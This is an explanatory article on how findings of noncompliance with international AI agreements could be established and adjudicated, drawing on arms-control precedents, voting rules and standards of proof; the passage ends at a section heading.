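# Establishing and adjudicating findings of noncompliance with AI agreements

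## What does it mean to find a state in breach of an AI agreement?

International AI agreements are commitments between governments about how they, and the companies on their territory, may build or use artificial intelligence. By December 2026 governments had signed one broad treaty and a number of looser declarations, and researchers had drafted far stricter texts that would cap the computation anyone may use to train a single model. Sooner or later one party to such an agreement will suspect another of breaking it. A finding of noncompliance is a formal decision, by a body with the authority to make it, that a party broke the agreement.

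Nuclear and chemical arms control have produced findings of noncompliance for decades, mostly through standing organisations like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. AI has no equivalent organisation yet, and most of what is known about how one might work comes from those older treaties.

### From a suspicion to a finding

A noncompliance case has four separate stages: an anomaly, a request for explanation, a finding and a response. Suppose two states have agreed to list every large data centre on their territory, and a commercial satellite photographs a windowless building, surrounded by cooling units and with a new electrical substation, that is on neither list. This is an anomaly, meaning an observation that does not fit what a party declared and that nobody has yet explained. The other state then asks for an explanation. There may be an innocent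 one, such as that the building mines cryptocurrency or opened a week after the reporting date, or the state may refuse to answer on grounds of military secrecy. Next, a body weighs the anomaly, the answer and any evidence from inspectors, and decides whether there was a breach. If everyone follows this order, other states respond only after that decision, with anything from a diplomatic note to withdrawal from the agreement.

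Any of these steps can fail while the others work. The satellite can miss the building. The host can stall for years, but if the agreement contains a duty to cooperate, refusing to explain breaches that duty, and the refusal is usually much easier to prove than the suspected violation. Governments also skip steps. One state may announce that another has cheated and retaliate the same day without consulting anyone else, but its announcement is still only an accusation, even if the intelligence behind it is good.

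In international law, a state breaches an obligation as soon as its conduct departs from what the obligation requires, whether or not anyone notices. A body can therefore find a breach that never occurred or miss one that did.

Fred Charles Iklé's *After Detection – What?* (1961) is the classic account of why detecting violations is not enough to deter them. When it was published, American and Soviet negotiators were arguing over whether seismographs could tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, and most research went into questions of that kind. Iklé thought the harder problem was what to do after detection. A government tempted to cheat worries less about being detected than about how other states will respond, and it weighs that response against what it stands to gain. Better instruments therefore deter cheating only if the states that own them are ready to act, politically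 and legally as well as militarily.

A state that discovers a breach usually needs the support of its public and allies to act, and most of them have not seen the evidence. The accused state will also be making its case to them. It can deny the facts, admit them but argue that the rule means something else, or blame a subordinate. These audiences may trade with the accused state or depend on it for protection. They also know that they will be expected to respond once they accept that a breach occurred, which gives a cautious government a reason to call the evidence inconclusive for as long as it credibly can.

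Even a breach that nobody disputes may go unpunished. In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force and was bringing back conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. In April the Council of the League of Nations formally condemned Germany, which was in effect a finding of breach. In June Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35 per cent the size of Britain's.

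### Noncompliance, missed reports and material breach

Noncompliance is the broadest term, covering any failure by a party to meet its obligations, large or small, deliberate or careless. A technical failure to report is a mild example. The state did nothing the agreement forbids, but it filed a declaration late or omitted a site because a ministry used last year's register. This is still noncompliance, and a body could formally find it so, though most would only ask for a correction.

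Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty that governs other treaties, defines material breach. A party commits a material breach if it repudiates the treaty without a ground that the Convention allows, or if it violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". The definition does not depend on intent, or on scale as such. In a treaty between two states, the injured party may invoke the breach as a ground for ending or suspending the treaty. In a treaty with more parties, the others can end or suspend it by unanimous agreement, and a party that the breach specially affects can suspend it between itself and the breaching state. If the treaty is of a kind where a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party", any other party may suspend its own performance. The drafters had disarmament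 in mind, but a cap on AI training would probably qualify too, since one state's secret training run above the cap would undermine the other parties' reason for restraint.

A reporting failure can also be a material breach. Suppose that states can check a cap on training only through a shared register of AI chips, and one state hides 50,000 chips from the register. Even if those chips sit idle, the state has broken the one provision that lets the others trust the cap.

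Article 60 does not appoint a judge to decide whether a breach occurred. A party that wants to rely on it must notify the others and, except in urgent cases, wait at least three months for objections. If another party objects, they must seek a settlement by peaceful means, which may well return them to arguing over whether the breach happened. The United States never ratified the Convention, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law. China is a party. These rules apply only to treaties, so if a government ignores a political declaration, others can accuse it of hypocrisy but have no treaty to suspend.

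Private companies train nearly all of the largest AI models, which creates a complication that missile treaties mostly lacked. If a company secretly exceeds a treaty's cap on training, its government has not necessarily broken the treaty, because under general international law a private firm's conduct counts as the state's own only if the state directs or controls it. A treaty can address this by requiring each party to prevent such training on its territory, so that the state's breach is its failure to police the company. The body making the finding then has to judge how hard the government tried, which is much less clear-cut than whether the training run took place.

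### What an AI agreement would regulate

Most proposals for strict limits start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. For today's language models a standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters that a company trains on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

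Such a run needs AI chips, which are processors that carry out huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, manages at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so 10,000 of them would need about 35 days for the run above. The chips sit in data centres, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another, and 10,000 H100s draw well over 10 megawatts. Arms controllers took an interest in compute because of these physical requirements. An algorithm fits on a memory stick, but chips in these quantities cost hundreds of millions of dollars and have to be housed somewhere.

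A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which particular limits or duties apply. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and places extra duties on its developer. A treaty could use a similar number as a ceiling. The counting rules would then matter as much as the number. Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP, and a laboratory trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, stops, and three months later trains the same model with another 3 × 10²⁴. The laboratory has gone over the cap by a fifth if the treaty adds the two runs together, but has stayed under it if the treaty counts each run separately.

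Caps are only one kind of duty that an AI agreement might contain, and the work of finding a breach varies a good deal with the kind. For a cap, the body has to estimate a quantity. For a duty to declare chips and data centres, it has to compare the declared list with what actually exists, as arms control inspectors have long done. For a duty to run safety tests before release, inspectors can easily establish that a developer ran no test at all, but a developer that ran a weak one will insist that it complied, and experts will then dispute what a proper test is. Bans on certain research, such as methods that would let AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, look hardest to judge, because some of that work needs only a few people and a modest number of chips, and it resembles permitted research from outside.

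### The agreements that exist in December 2026

No international agreement on AI has a body that can formally find a state in breach. The nearest equivalent is the EU's Court of Justice, which can rule that a member state has failed to carry out the AI Act, but the Act is EU legislation rather than an international agreement.

The broad treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026). Canada, Iceland, Israel and Japan are among those that have signed but not ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.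 The convention takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three required from members.

Even if the convention enters into force, no body will have the power to find a party in breach. Under Article 24, each party must report to a Conference of the Parties, made up of the member governments, on what it has done to apply the convention. The first report is due within two years of joining, and others follow periodically. The Conference can recommend how to interpret and apply the text, and can help parties reach a friendly settlement. Article 29 requires states in a dispute to negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice.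 There are no inspectors and no procedure for voting that a party has failed in its duties, so a pointed recommendation is about as close as the Conference could come to finding a breach. The convention also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. A party could therefore secretly train the world's largest model in a military data centre without breaching it.

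The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November 2026, is a political declaration that national leaders and company heads signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, with Japan and the United Kingdom among the additions, and nine companies. Neither list includes the United States or China. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported that by 23 November President Emmanuel Macron of France was counting 18 heads of state and government.

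The signers of the Paris Call promise "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards. But each country's own authorities establish or recognise those standards and, with help from outside evaluators, oversee compliance. A government that suspected another signer of breaking the promise would have nowhere to take the complaint. As for international arrangements, the signers say only that they see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing information about incidents. The French group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*).

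The published versions also differ slightly. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the urgent priorities, but the same sentence in the Canadian text omits it, perhaps because the Canadian government posted an earlier draft. This hardly matters for a declaration, but in a treaty dispute the accused state's lawyers would raise it first. Treaties have an official text with a designated keeper partly for that reason.

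In September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They urged UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution could gather facts and call a meeting, but the leaders left open whether anyone at the meeting could decide that a state had broken a rule.

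UN Secretary-General António Guterres had argued the same month that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he called on member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. allAfrica lists common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models" among the framework's elements. Guterres did not propose a body to judge governments, which is a different job from overseeing models. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should also agree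 on common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The two existing UN bodies have other purposes. The scientific panel of 40 experts, whose creation Guterres described in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026), is meant to give all countries the same evidence to work from. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for discussion. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will be responsible for the one-year deadline.

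The United States and China, which any serious limit on AI would have to bind, have so far dealt with each other directly. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, with a dialogue on AI to follow in November. Such a channel could serve the second of the four steps, asking for an explanation, but not the third. After President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). "Involved" could mean that a commander approves every strike or only that an officer switched the system on. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans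 in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Until they do, it is hard to imagine what conduct would breach it.

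## Who decides that a breach has occurred?

Even a precisely worded rule needs somebody to apply it, and arms control treaties have given that job to very different bodies. Under some treaties, governments judge each other's compliance directly, or a technical organisation collects data and governments draw their own conclusions. Under others, an expert secretariat reports to a council of states, which votes. Some cases go to investigators appointed for that case alone, to a court, or to the UN Security Council. Many treaties combine two or three of these designs, so several bodies can handle the same case.

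### Each side judges the other

The first US-Soviet agreement to limit nuclear missiles, SALT I of 1972, set the pattern for treaties between two powers. Each government gathered its own evidence, mostly by satellite, and took complaints to a joint commission that met in private. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, had a similar commission, and so did New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Only the two parties sat on these commissions, and neither could outvote the other, so a commission could find a breach only if the accused party conceded it.

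Occasionally the accused state has settled the question itself by admitting the breach. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where a 1972 treaty on missile defence did not allow one. The Soviet government insisted for years that the radar was for tracking spacecraft. It admitted the violation only in October 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted better relations with the United States.

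New START gave both sides much more information. Each could make 18 on-site inspections a year, and they exchanged figures on their forces every six months. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). When the US Senate approved the treaty, it required the President to certify by 31 January each year that Russia was complying or to describe in detail how it was not. The President delegated the task to the Secretary of State, who passed it to an under secretary, so a senior official of one party judged whether the other was complying.

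The dispute that led to the January 2023 finding began when the two countries agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 the United States gave notice that it wanted to resume inspections, and Russia exempted all its facilities from them. It cited a clause on temporary exemptions in the treaty's protocol and complained that visa and travel restrictions were keeping its own inspectors out of the United States. In November Russia called off a meeting of the joint commission in Cairo shortly before it was due to start, then refused to reschedule it, although the treaty allowed a delay of at most 45 days.

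The State Department found Russia in noncompliance on both counts. It rejected the Russian defence on inspections because the exemption clause was meant for specific conditions at specific facilities, and Russia had named none. Russia did not deny that it had turned the inspectors away, so this part of the dispute was about what the treaty permitted.

The department was more careful about the treaty's central limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia had declared 1,549 in September 2022. Without inspections, the United States could not determine that Russia had stayed within the limit all year, though it thought Russia was probably under it at the end of December. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, reported that the department therefore recorded a concern but made no finding of noncompliance. Two years later, in its *Report to Congress on Implementation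 of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department distinguished between large and small breaches of the limit. It had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limit on a large scale in 2024, but thought Russia might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. In both reports, the department separately assessed whether Russia's noncompliance threatened American national security and concluded that it did not.

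Russia had no formal part in this process. It could have argued its case in the joint commission, but it was refusing to meet there. It publicly rejected the findings and made its own accusations. On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, and the Foreign Ministry declared the United States to be in material breach. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and treated each notification that Russia then failed to send as a further violation. Each side had now made a finding against the other, and nobody had the authority to decide between them. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

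A government that judges its rivals also answers to politicians at home. Eight days before the 2023 report, Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to the State Department with concerns about Russian violations, according to the committee's *Chairman McCaul on Russia's Failure to Comply With New START* (2023). The letter probably made little difference, since Russia had announced both refusals itself. In a less clear case, such pressure could matter a lot, and it could come from officials who want to save a treaty as well as legislators who distrust it.

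### A technical body that leaves the judgement to states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs more than 300 monitoring facilities worldwide that detect shock waves in the ground, sea and air and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. One hour after an event, its data centre sends member states an automatic list of what the stations detected. It sends fuller lists at four and six hours, and analysts issue a reviewed bulletin within two days. Radioactive traces can take weeks to detect because the wind has to carry them to a station. Every member has access to all of this, including the raw data, so a state under suspicion sees the same records as its accuser. Governments decide what the data mean, and the CTBTO's *International Data Centre* describes the "final judgement" on a suspicious event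 as each country's prerogative.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty leaves governments to judge what caused an event. The treaty organisation's (CTBTO's) staff may screen out events that look natural and help a government identify the cause of an event, but the treaty treats that analysis as the government's own. When North Korea tested a nuclear device in January 2016, the head of the CTBTO announced an unusual seismic event and made his condemnation conditional on its being a nuclear test.

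In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly setting off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 near its Lop Nur test site in Xinjiang. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the event had a magnitude of about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China denied the accusation, and its embassy in Washington called it political manipulation and a pretext for new American tests, according to NDTV's *How A 2020 Tremor Through Central Asia Unmasked China's Nuclear Secrets*.

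Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's Executive Secretary, confirmed on 17 February that its monitoring network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time in question. The network can identify nuclear explosions only if they are equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller. Floyd concluded that nobody could confidently assess their cause from these data alone (CTBTO, 2026).

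The CTBTO's mandate is limited, but the data were also too weak to support a different answer, and a body with full power to judge should have given the same one. The common network did at least establish that something had shaken the ground. Analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, had searched several geological databases and found no seismic event at the test site that day, according to their *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

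Floyd added that the treaty provides further tools for disputed claims, including on-site inspections, but members cannot use them until the treaty enters into force. That requires nine more ratifications, including those of China and the United States.

### Secretariats that report and councils that vote

Under Article XII of the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspectors report noncompliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a council of 35 member states. The Board decides whether noncompliance has occurred. If it has, the Board calls on the state to remedy the noncompliance and informs the Agency's members and the United Nations.

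The IAEA Statute requires a two-thirds majority to set the Agency's budget, but most other decisions, including findings of noncompliance, need only a simple majority of those present and voting. Abstentions do not count as votes, so a finding could in theory pass by 10 votes to 9 with 16 abstentions, although governments would hardly treat such a result as settled.

The outgoing Board designates the states most advanced in nuclear technology for some of the seats, and the Agency's full membership elects the other 22, taking regional balance into account. The Board therefore always includes countries with deep expertise, which also tend to have strong interests in the outcome. Agency staff may not take instructions from any government, and governments promise not to influence them. But the Director General works under the Board's authority and needs its votes to be reappointed.

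The standard agreement on inspections gives a state under suspicion the right to take part in the Board's discussion of its case. If the state holds a seat on the Board, it can also vote, because the Statute's voting article makes no exception for the accused.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, works similarly but has a higher voting threshold. Its Executive Council has 41 members, and a decision of substance needs two-thirds of all of them, or 28 votes, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against. The test-ban treaty would apply the same rule to a council of 51, requiring 34 votes. Under the treaty text that the CTBTO publishes, the accuser and the accused could both speak when the council discussed an inspection, but neither could vote. The accused would also have 48 hours to comment on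 the inspectors' draft report, and the head of the secretariat would have to attach those comments to the final version. Researchers have copied this general arrangement for AI. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty with its own Executive Council.

### Investigators and judges from outside

In March 1984, during the Iran-Iraq War, UN Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar sent four specialists from Australia, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland to Iran, which had accused Iraq of using chemical weapons. They examined patients, took samples, and unanimously concluded that mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun had been used. Their task was to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, and they did not name the user, but a later mission named Iraq in 1986.

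Experts on a fact-finding mission reach their conclusions among themselves, without a vote by governments. The accused government can usually give its side and offer evidence, and it controls access to its territory. Political influence enters earlier, in decisions about whether to send a mission and which questions it may answer. Governments that dislike the likely answer focus on influencing those decisions, as Russia did when it contested the OPCW's right to let its investigators in Syria name perpetrators.

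A court offers the accused the fullest hearing. At the International Court of Justice, both sides file written arguments and plead in person, and a state with no judge of its nationality on the court may appoint one for the case. A majority of the judges decides. But the court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The IAEA Statute sends unresolved disputes about its meaning to the court unless the parties choose another method, whereas the test-ban treaty requires both sides to agree before a dispute goes there.

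The International Court of Justice can rule on whether a state has breached its obligations only if that state has consented to its jurisdiction. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed cases there against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to pursue disarmament. Six of them had not accepted the court's jurisdiction, so those cases never began. In October 2016 the court dismissed the other three, against India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. The court never considered whether any of the three states had met its obligations.

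States can also set up an arbitral panel, usually of three or five people whom the parties help to choose. Arbitration is quicker and lets the parties pick specialists, but the accused state still has to consent, either in the treaty or after the dispute arises.

### The Security Council

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors or council. A party that suspects a violation can call for consultations under Article V, or complain under Article VI to the UN Security Council, which may order an investigation. No party used Article VI in the convention's first half-century.

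After invading Ukraine, Russia accused the Ukrainian and American governments of running a biological weapons programme there. It first called a consultative meeting, which ended in September 2022 without consensus, although a large majority of the participants rejected the allegations, according to The Trench's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*. In October, Russia sent the Security Council a 310-page complaint and a draft resolution. The resolution would have set up a commission of the Council's 15 member states to investigate, as Lederer (2022) reported for the Associated Press. The investigators would therefore have included both Russia, which made the accusation, and the United States, which was one of the accused.

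On 2 November only China joined Russia in voting for the resolution. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. As Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) had explained before the vote, a resolution of this kind needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even if its three opponents had no veto.

Some of the abstentions had little to do with the evidence. The Norwegian diplomat Trine Heimerback explained in Norway's *SC* (2022) that Norway abstained to avoid a bad precedent and protect future requests made in good faith. Norway had read the Russian documents and thought they were mainly assertions and interpretations. A vote like this combines a government's view of the evidence with its views of the procedure and the state making the complaint. Because the Council refused to investigate, it made no finding on whether the convention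 had been broken.

The United States and Ukraine were both accused, but only the United States had a seat on the Council, with a vote and a veto. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but Council members have largely ignored that rule for decades.

### How voting rules change the errors

A voting rule that guards against false findings usually makes missed breaches likelier, and the reverse.

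In a hypothetical council of nine states, each state votes independently and has a 70 per cent chance of being right. A finding needs five votes under a simple majority rule and six under a two-thirds rule, the most common kind of supermajority. Under consensus, a single objection blocks a finding, while under reverse consensus a proposed finding stands unless every member rejects it. If nobody abstains, the chances are as follows.

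| Rule | Chance of finding a real breach | Chance of finding a breach that never happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 90% | 10% |
| Two-thirds majority | 73% | 2.5% |
| Consensus | 4% | 0.002% |
| Reverse consensus | over 99.9% | 96% |

A body that decides by consensus will almost never wrongly find a party in breach, because it almost never finds any party in breach. If the accused party has a seat, it can block the finding, so the chance of one is close to zero whatever the evidence. The September 2022 consultative meeting on biological weapons worked by consensus, and neither the accusers nor the accused could get it to reach a conclusion.

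Reverse consensus makes sense when another body has already judged the case. If the council were the only body to examine it, the rule would be as absurd as it looks in the table. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel of specialists, usually three, hears a trade dispute, and its report takes effect unless one side appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The error rate is then essentially the panel's. Before 1995 the rule was ordinary consensus, and a losing country could block the report against it. Since December 2019 the appeal body has been unable to sit because the United States has refused to approve new judges, so a losing country can again block a report by appealing, which leaves the case unresolved. Arms control has little that resembles reverse consensus, although a test-ban inspection, once under way, would continue unless a majority of the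 council stopped it.

The assumption that states vote independently is wrong, and it affects the risk of a false finding. Suppose the nine members form three blocs of three, and each bloc votes together with the same 70 per cent chance of being right. Under a simple majority, the risk of a false finding rises from 10 to about 22 per cent. Requiring two-thirds no longer lowers the risk, because two blocs are enough to meet either threshold. A two-thirds rule protects an accused state best when its opponents hold more than half the seats but fewer than two-thirds, since they then need votes from outside their own group. The same rule also lets a minority block a finding against an ally. In the OPCW's council, 14 of the 41 members can prevent a decision by abstaining.

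### Speed, blocking and acceptance

A government can judge another's compliance as soon as its own officials write up a finding. The United States issued its findings on New START less than six months after Russia refused inspections, and some of that delay was due to the annual reporting date. The Security Council can also act quickly, as when it voted on Russia's complaint nine days after the date of Russia's letter. Secretariats need months when inspectors have to travel and laboratories have to test samples. Courts are the slowest, and the Marshall Islands waited two and a half years to learn that its cases could not proceed.

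The bodies with the best evidence are rarely the most independent. Large powers have satellites and spies that no secretariat can match, but they also have the strongest motives to reach a particular answer. International staff and outside investigators have technical skill and some protection from governments. Judges have more protection, but they need experts to explain the evidence. A council of diplomats has neither advantage, so the quality of its findings depends on the reports it receives and on its willingness to follow them.

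Every design gives governments some way to block a finding. Russia stopped New START's joint commission from working by staying away. A third of a council can withhold its votes, a suspected state can keep investigators out, and most governments can avoid a court by never accepting its jurisdiction. For an AI agreement, the Security Council looks like the worst choice because the United States and China can both veto its decisions.

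The accused seldom accepts a finding, whoever makes it. Governments that lost WTO cases mostly complied while the appeal system worked, but the stakes were tariffs and subsidies, and all members expected to win some cases and lose some. In security disputes, a more realistic test may be whether third countries, the audience Iklé worried about, believe the finding. A verdict from a rival's foreign ministry does little to persuade them, whereas they can check a report from neutral inspectors that has the accused state's comments attached.

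### Should experts or governments make the finding?

Many people who design systems for judging compliance want experts to establish the facts and governments to decide what follows. Some research on AI verification assumes a similar split. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes an agreement's rules, the institutions that settle disputes, and the technical means of checking compliance, but analyses only the technical means.

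The argument for separating technical fact-finding from the political decision on a breach is that a vote cannot change how many warheads or chips a country has. Diplomats who vote on the facts will be tempted to support whichever findings suit them. This is harder to hide if a technical report exists before the vote, and other governments can still use the report if the council deadlocks. Separation may also protect the inspectors, because a host has less reason to shut them out if they only measure and describe while others make any accusation.

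Critics of this division reply that a formal finding can end a treaty or lead to sanctions, and in an extreme case may help to justify the use of force, so unelected international officials should not be able to start that process by themselves. Governments also have to bear the burden of acting on a finding, and they are more likely to act if they have voted for it.

Fact and politics are also harder to separate than the argument for separation suggests. Whether a clause on temporary exemptions can cover every missile base in Russia is a legal question that cannot be settled by measurement. AI cases would raise more such questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists problems that an international verifier would face, such as how to act on ambiguous signs of a violation, whether to blame a cloud company or its customer, and whether a government was behind a company's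 breach. Experts could estimate how much computation a data centre had used, but they could not measure whether its government had policed it properly. If a particular word in a report automatically sends a case to the Security Council, the report's writers will think hard before using it, however good the evidence.

These objections count against letting a secretariat make the finding alone, but much less against having it state publicly, before any vote, what it thinks happened and how sure it is. The American reports on New START show that even a single foreign ministry can keep the questions separate. It treated Russia's refusals as breaches, the warhead count as uncertain and the threat to national security as a separate matter. Under an AI treaty, a secretariat could publish its estimate of the computation used, and a council could decide whether this broke the treaty. The council could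 still ignore an inconvenient report, but doing so would at least be embarrassing if it had to vote by a fixed date and give written reasons for departing from the secretariat's assessment.

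## How strong must the evidence be, and who has to prove what?

A council that gives written reasons for its decision has to state how sure it was that a breach occurred and how sure it needed to be. The required degree of certainty is called the standard of proof. The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Arms control treaties rarely specify the standard and often leave the burden unclear, so governments argue about both during a case, when they already know which outcome they want.

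### From suspicion to conclusive proof

International bodies have used at least five standards.

| Standard | Roughly what it demands | A body that has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Reliable material suggests a breach, but innocent explanations remain open | The UN commission of inquiry on Darfur (2005), for naming suspects |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | A sensible and cautious person would conclude that it happened | The OPCW's investigators in Syria |
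| Balance of probabilities | A breach is more likely than not | Many arbitral tribunals |
| Clear and convincing evidence | A breach is much more likely than not | The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, for violations of the laws of war |
| Fully conclusive evidence | No reasonable doubt remains | The International Court of Justice, for genocide |

These bodies do not attach percentages to the phrases, and the order is only approximate. Sources also disagree about which standard is normal. When the OPCW (2026) concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita, it described "reasonable grounds" as the standard that international fact-finding bodies consistently adopt. Carlson (2022), a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, writes in *IAEA safeguards* that the usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities.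 Carlson cites a study of courts and tribunals, which may explain the difference. Researchers at the Geneva Academy found the practice so unsettled that they asked whether fact-finding bodies have a minimum standard at all.

Evidence that makes a breach 45 per cent likely might well meet the OPCW's standard, but it would fail Carlson's. If a treaty names no standard, each council member can apply its own, and can demand stronger evidence against friendly states.

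### Mines off the Albanian coast

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) explained its approach to proof in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the first dispute between states that it decided. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, just off Albania, and 44 sailors died. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines from the same waters. The ICJ considered three British accusations, each easier to prove than the one before.

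Britain first claimed that Albania had laid the mines itself. Albania answered that it had no navy, Britain offered no evidence, and the court did not consider the claim further. Britain then argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, testified to seeing mines loaded onto two minesweepers at the port of Sibenik a few days before the explosions. The court sent its own experts to Sibenik, but decided that even if the testimony was true, it did not show that those ships had laid the mines in Albanian waters. It held that such a grave charge against a state required more certainty.

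The last claim was that Albania must have known about the mines in its waters, whoever laid them. The court held that a state's control of its territory does not prove that the state knew of everything that happened there, and does not shift the burden of proof. The state may still have to give an explanation, and it cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. Because its control keeps the victim away from direct evidence, the victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

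Britain's circumstantial evidence was strong enough. Albania had watched the channel closely since May and had fired towards British cruisers. After the minesweeping, it protested about the British ships but not about the minefield, and it opened no inquiry, although Greece had opened one immediately. The court's experts calculated that whoever laid the mines had needed at least two hours and had at times been within about 500 metres of the shore. In January 1949, the experts sent a small, blacked-out motor vessel past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night. Observers heard it at 1,800 metres and saw it at 570. The court concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge, and held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships.

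Britain therefore lost on its most serious accusation but won on a lesser one, using largely the same facts. An accuser under an AI agreement might likewise be unable to show that a government ordered a company's illegal training run, but able to show that the government must have known about it, for instance because the state grid had been supplying the building with 100 megawatts.

In 2007 the court matched the standard of proof to the accusation more explicitly. Bosnia and Herzegovina had accused Serbia of genocide during the Bosnian war. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), Bosnia needed "fully conclusive" evidence both that genocide had taken place and that Serbia was responsible. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish genocide, the court required a "high level of certainty" appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. It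 ruled that the massacre at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men, was genocide. It did not attribute the massacre to Serbia but held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent it.

Serbia had refused to produce the full text of certain documents. Bosnia twice asked the court to call for unedited copies. The court declined, noting that Bosnia already had extensive evidence from the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It added that it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that the court might draw its own conclusions from the refusal. The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented, arguing that a refusal like Serbia's should have shifted the burden of proof or at least allowed the court to draw inferences more freely. An AI treaty would need a rule for such refusals, since a government accused of hiding a training run will nearly always hold the best records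 of it.

These strict standards apply to grave accusations. In other cases, the court applies a flexible requirement that depends on the context, according to Amanda Bills's Lund University thesis on the court's practice.

### Two ways to allocate the burden

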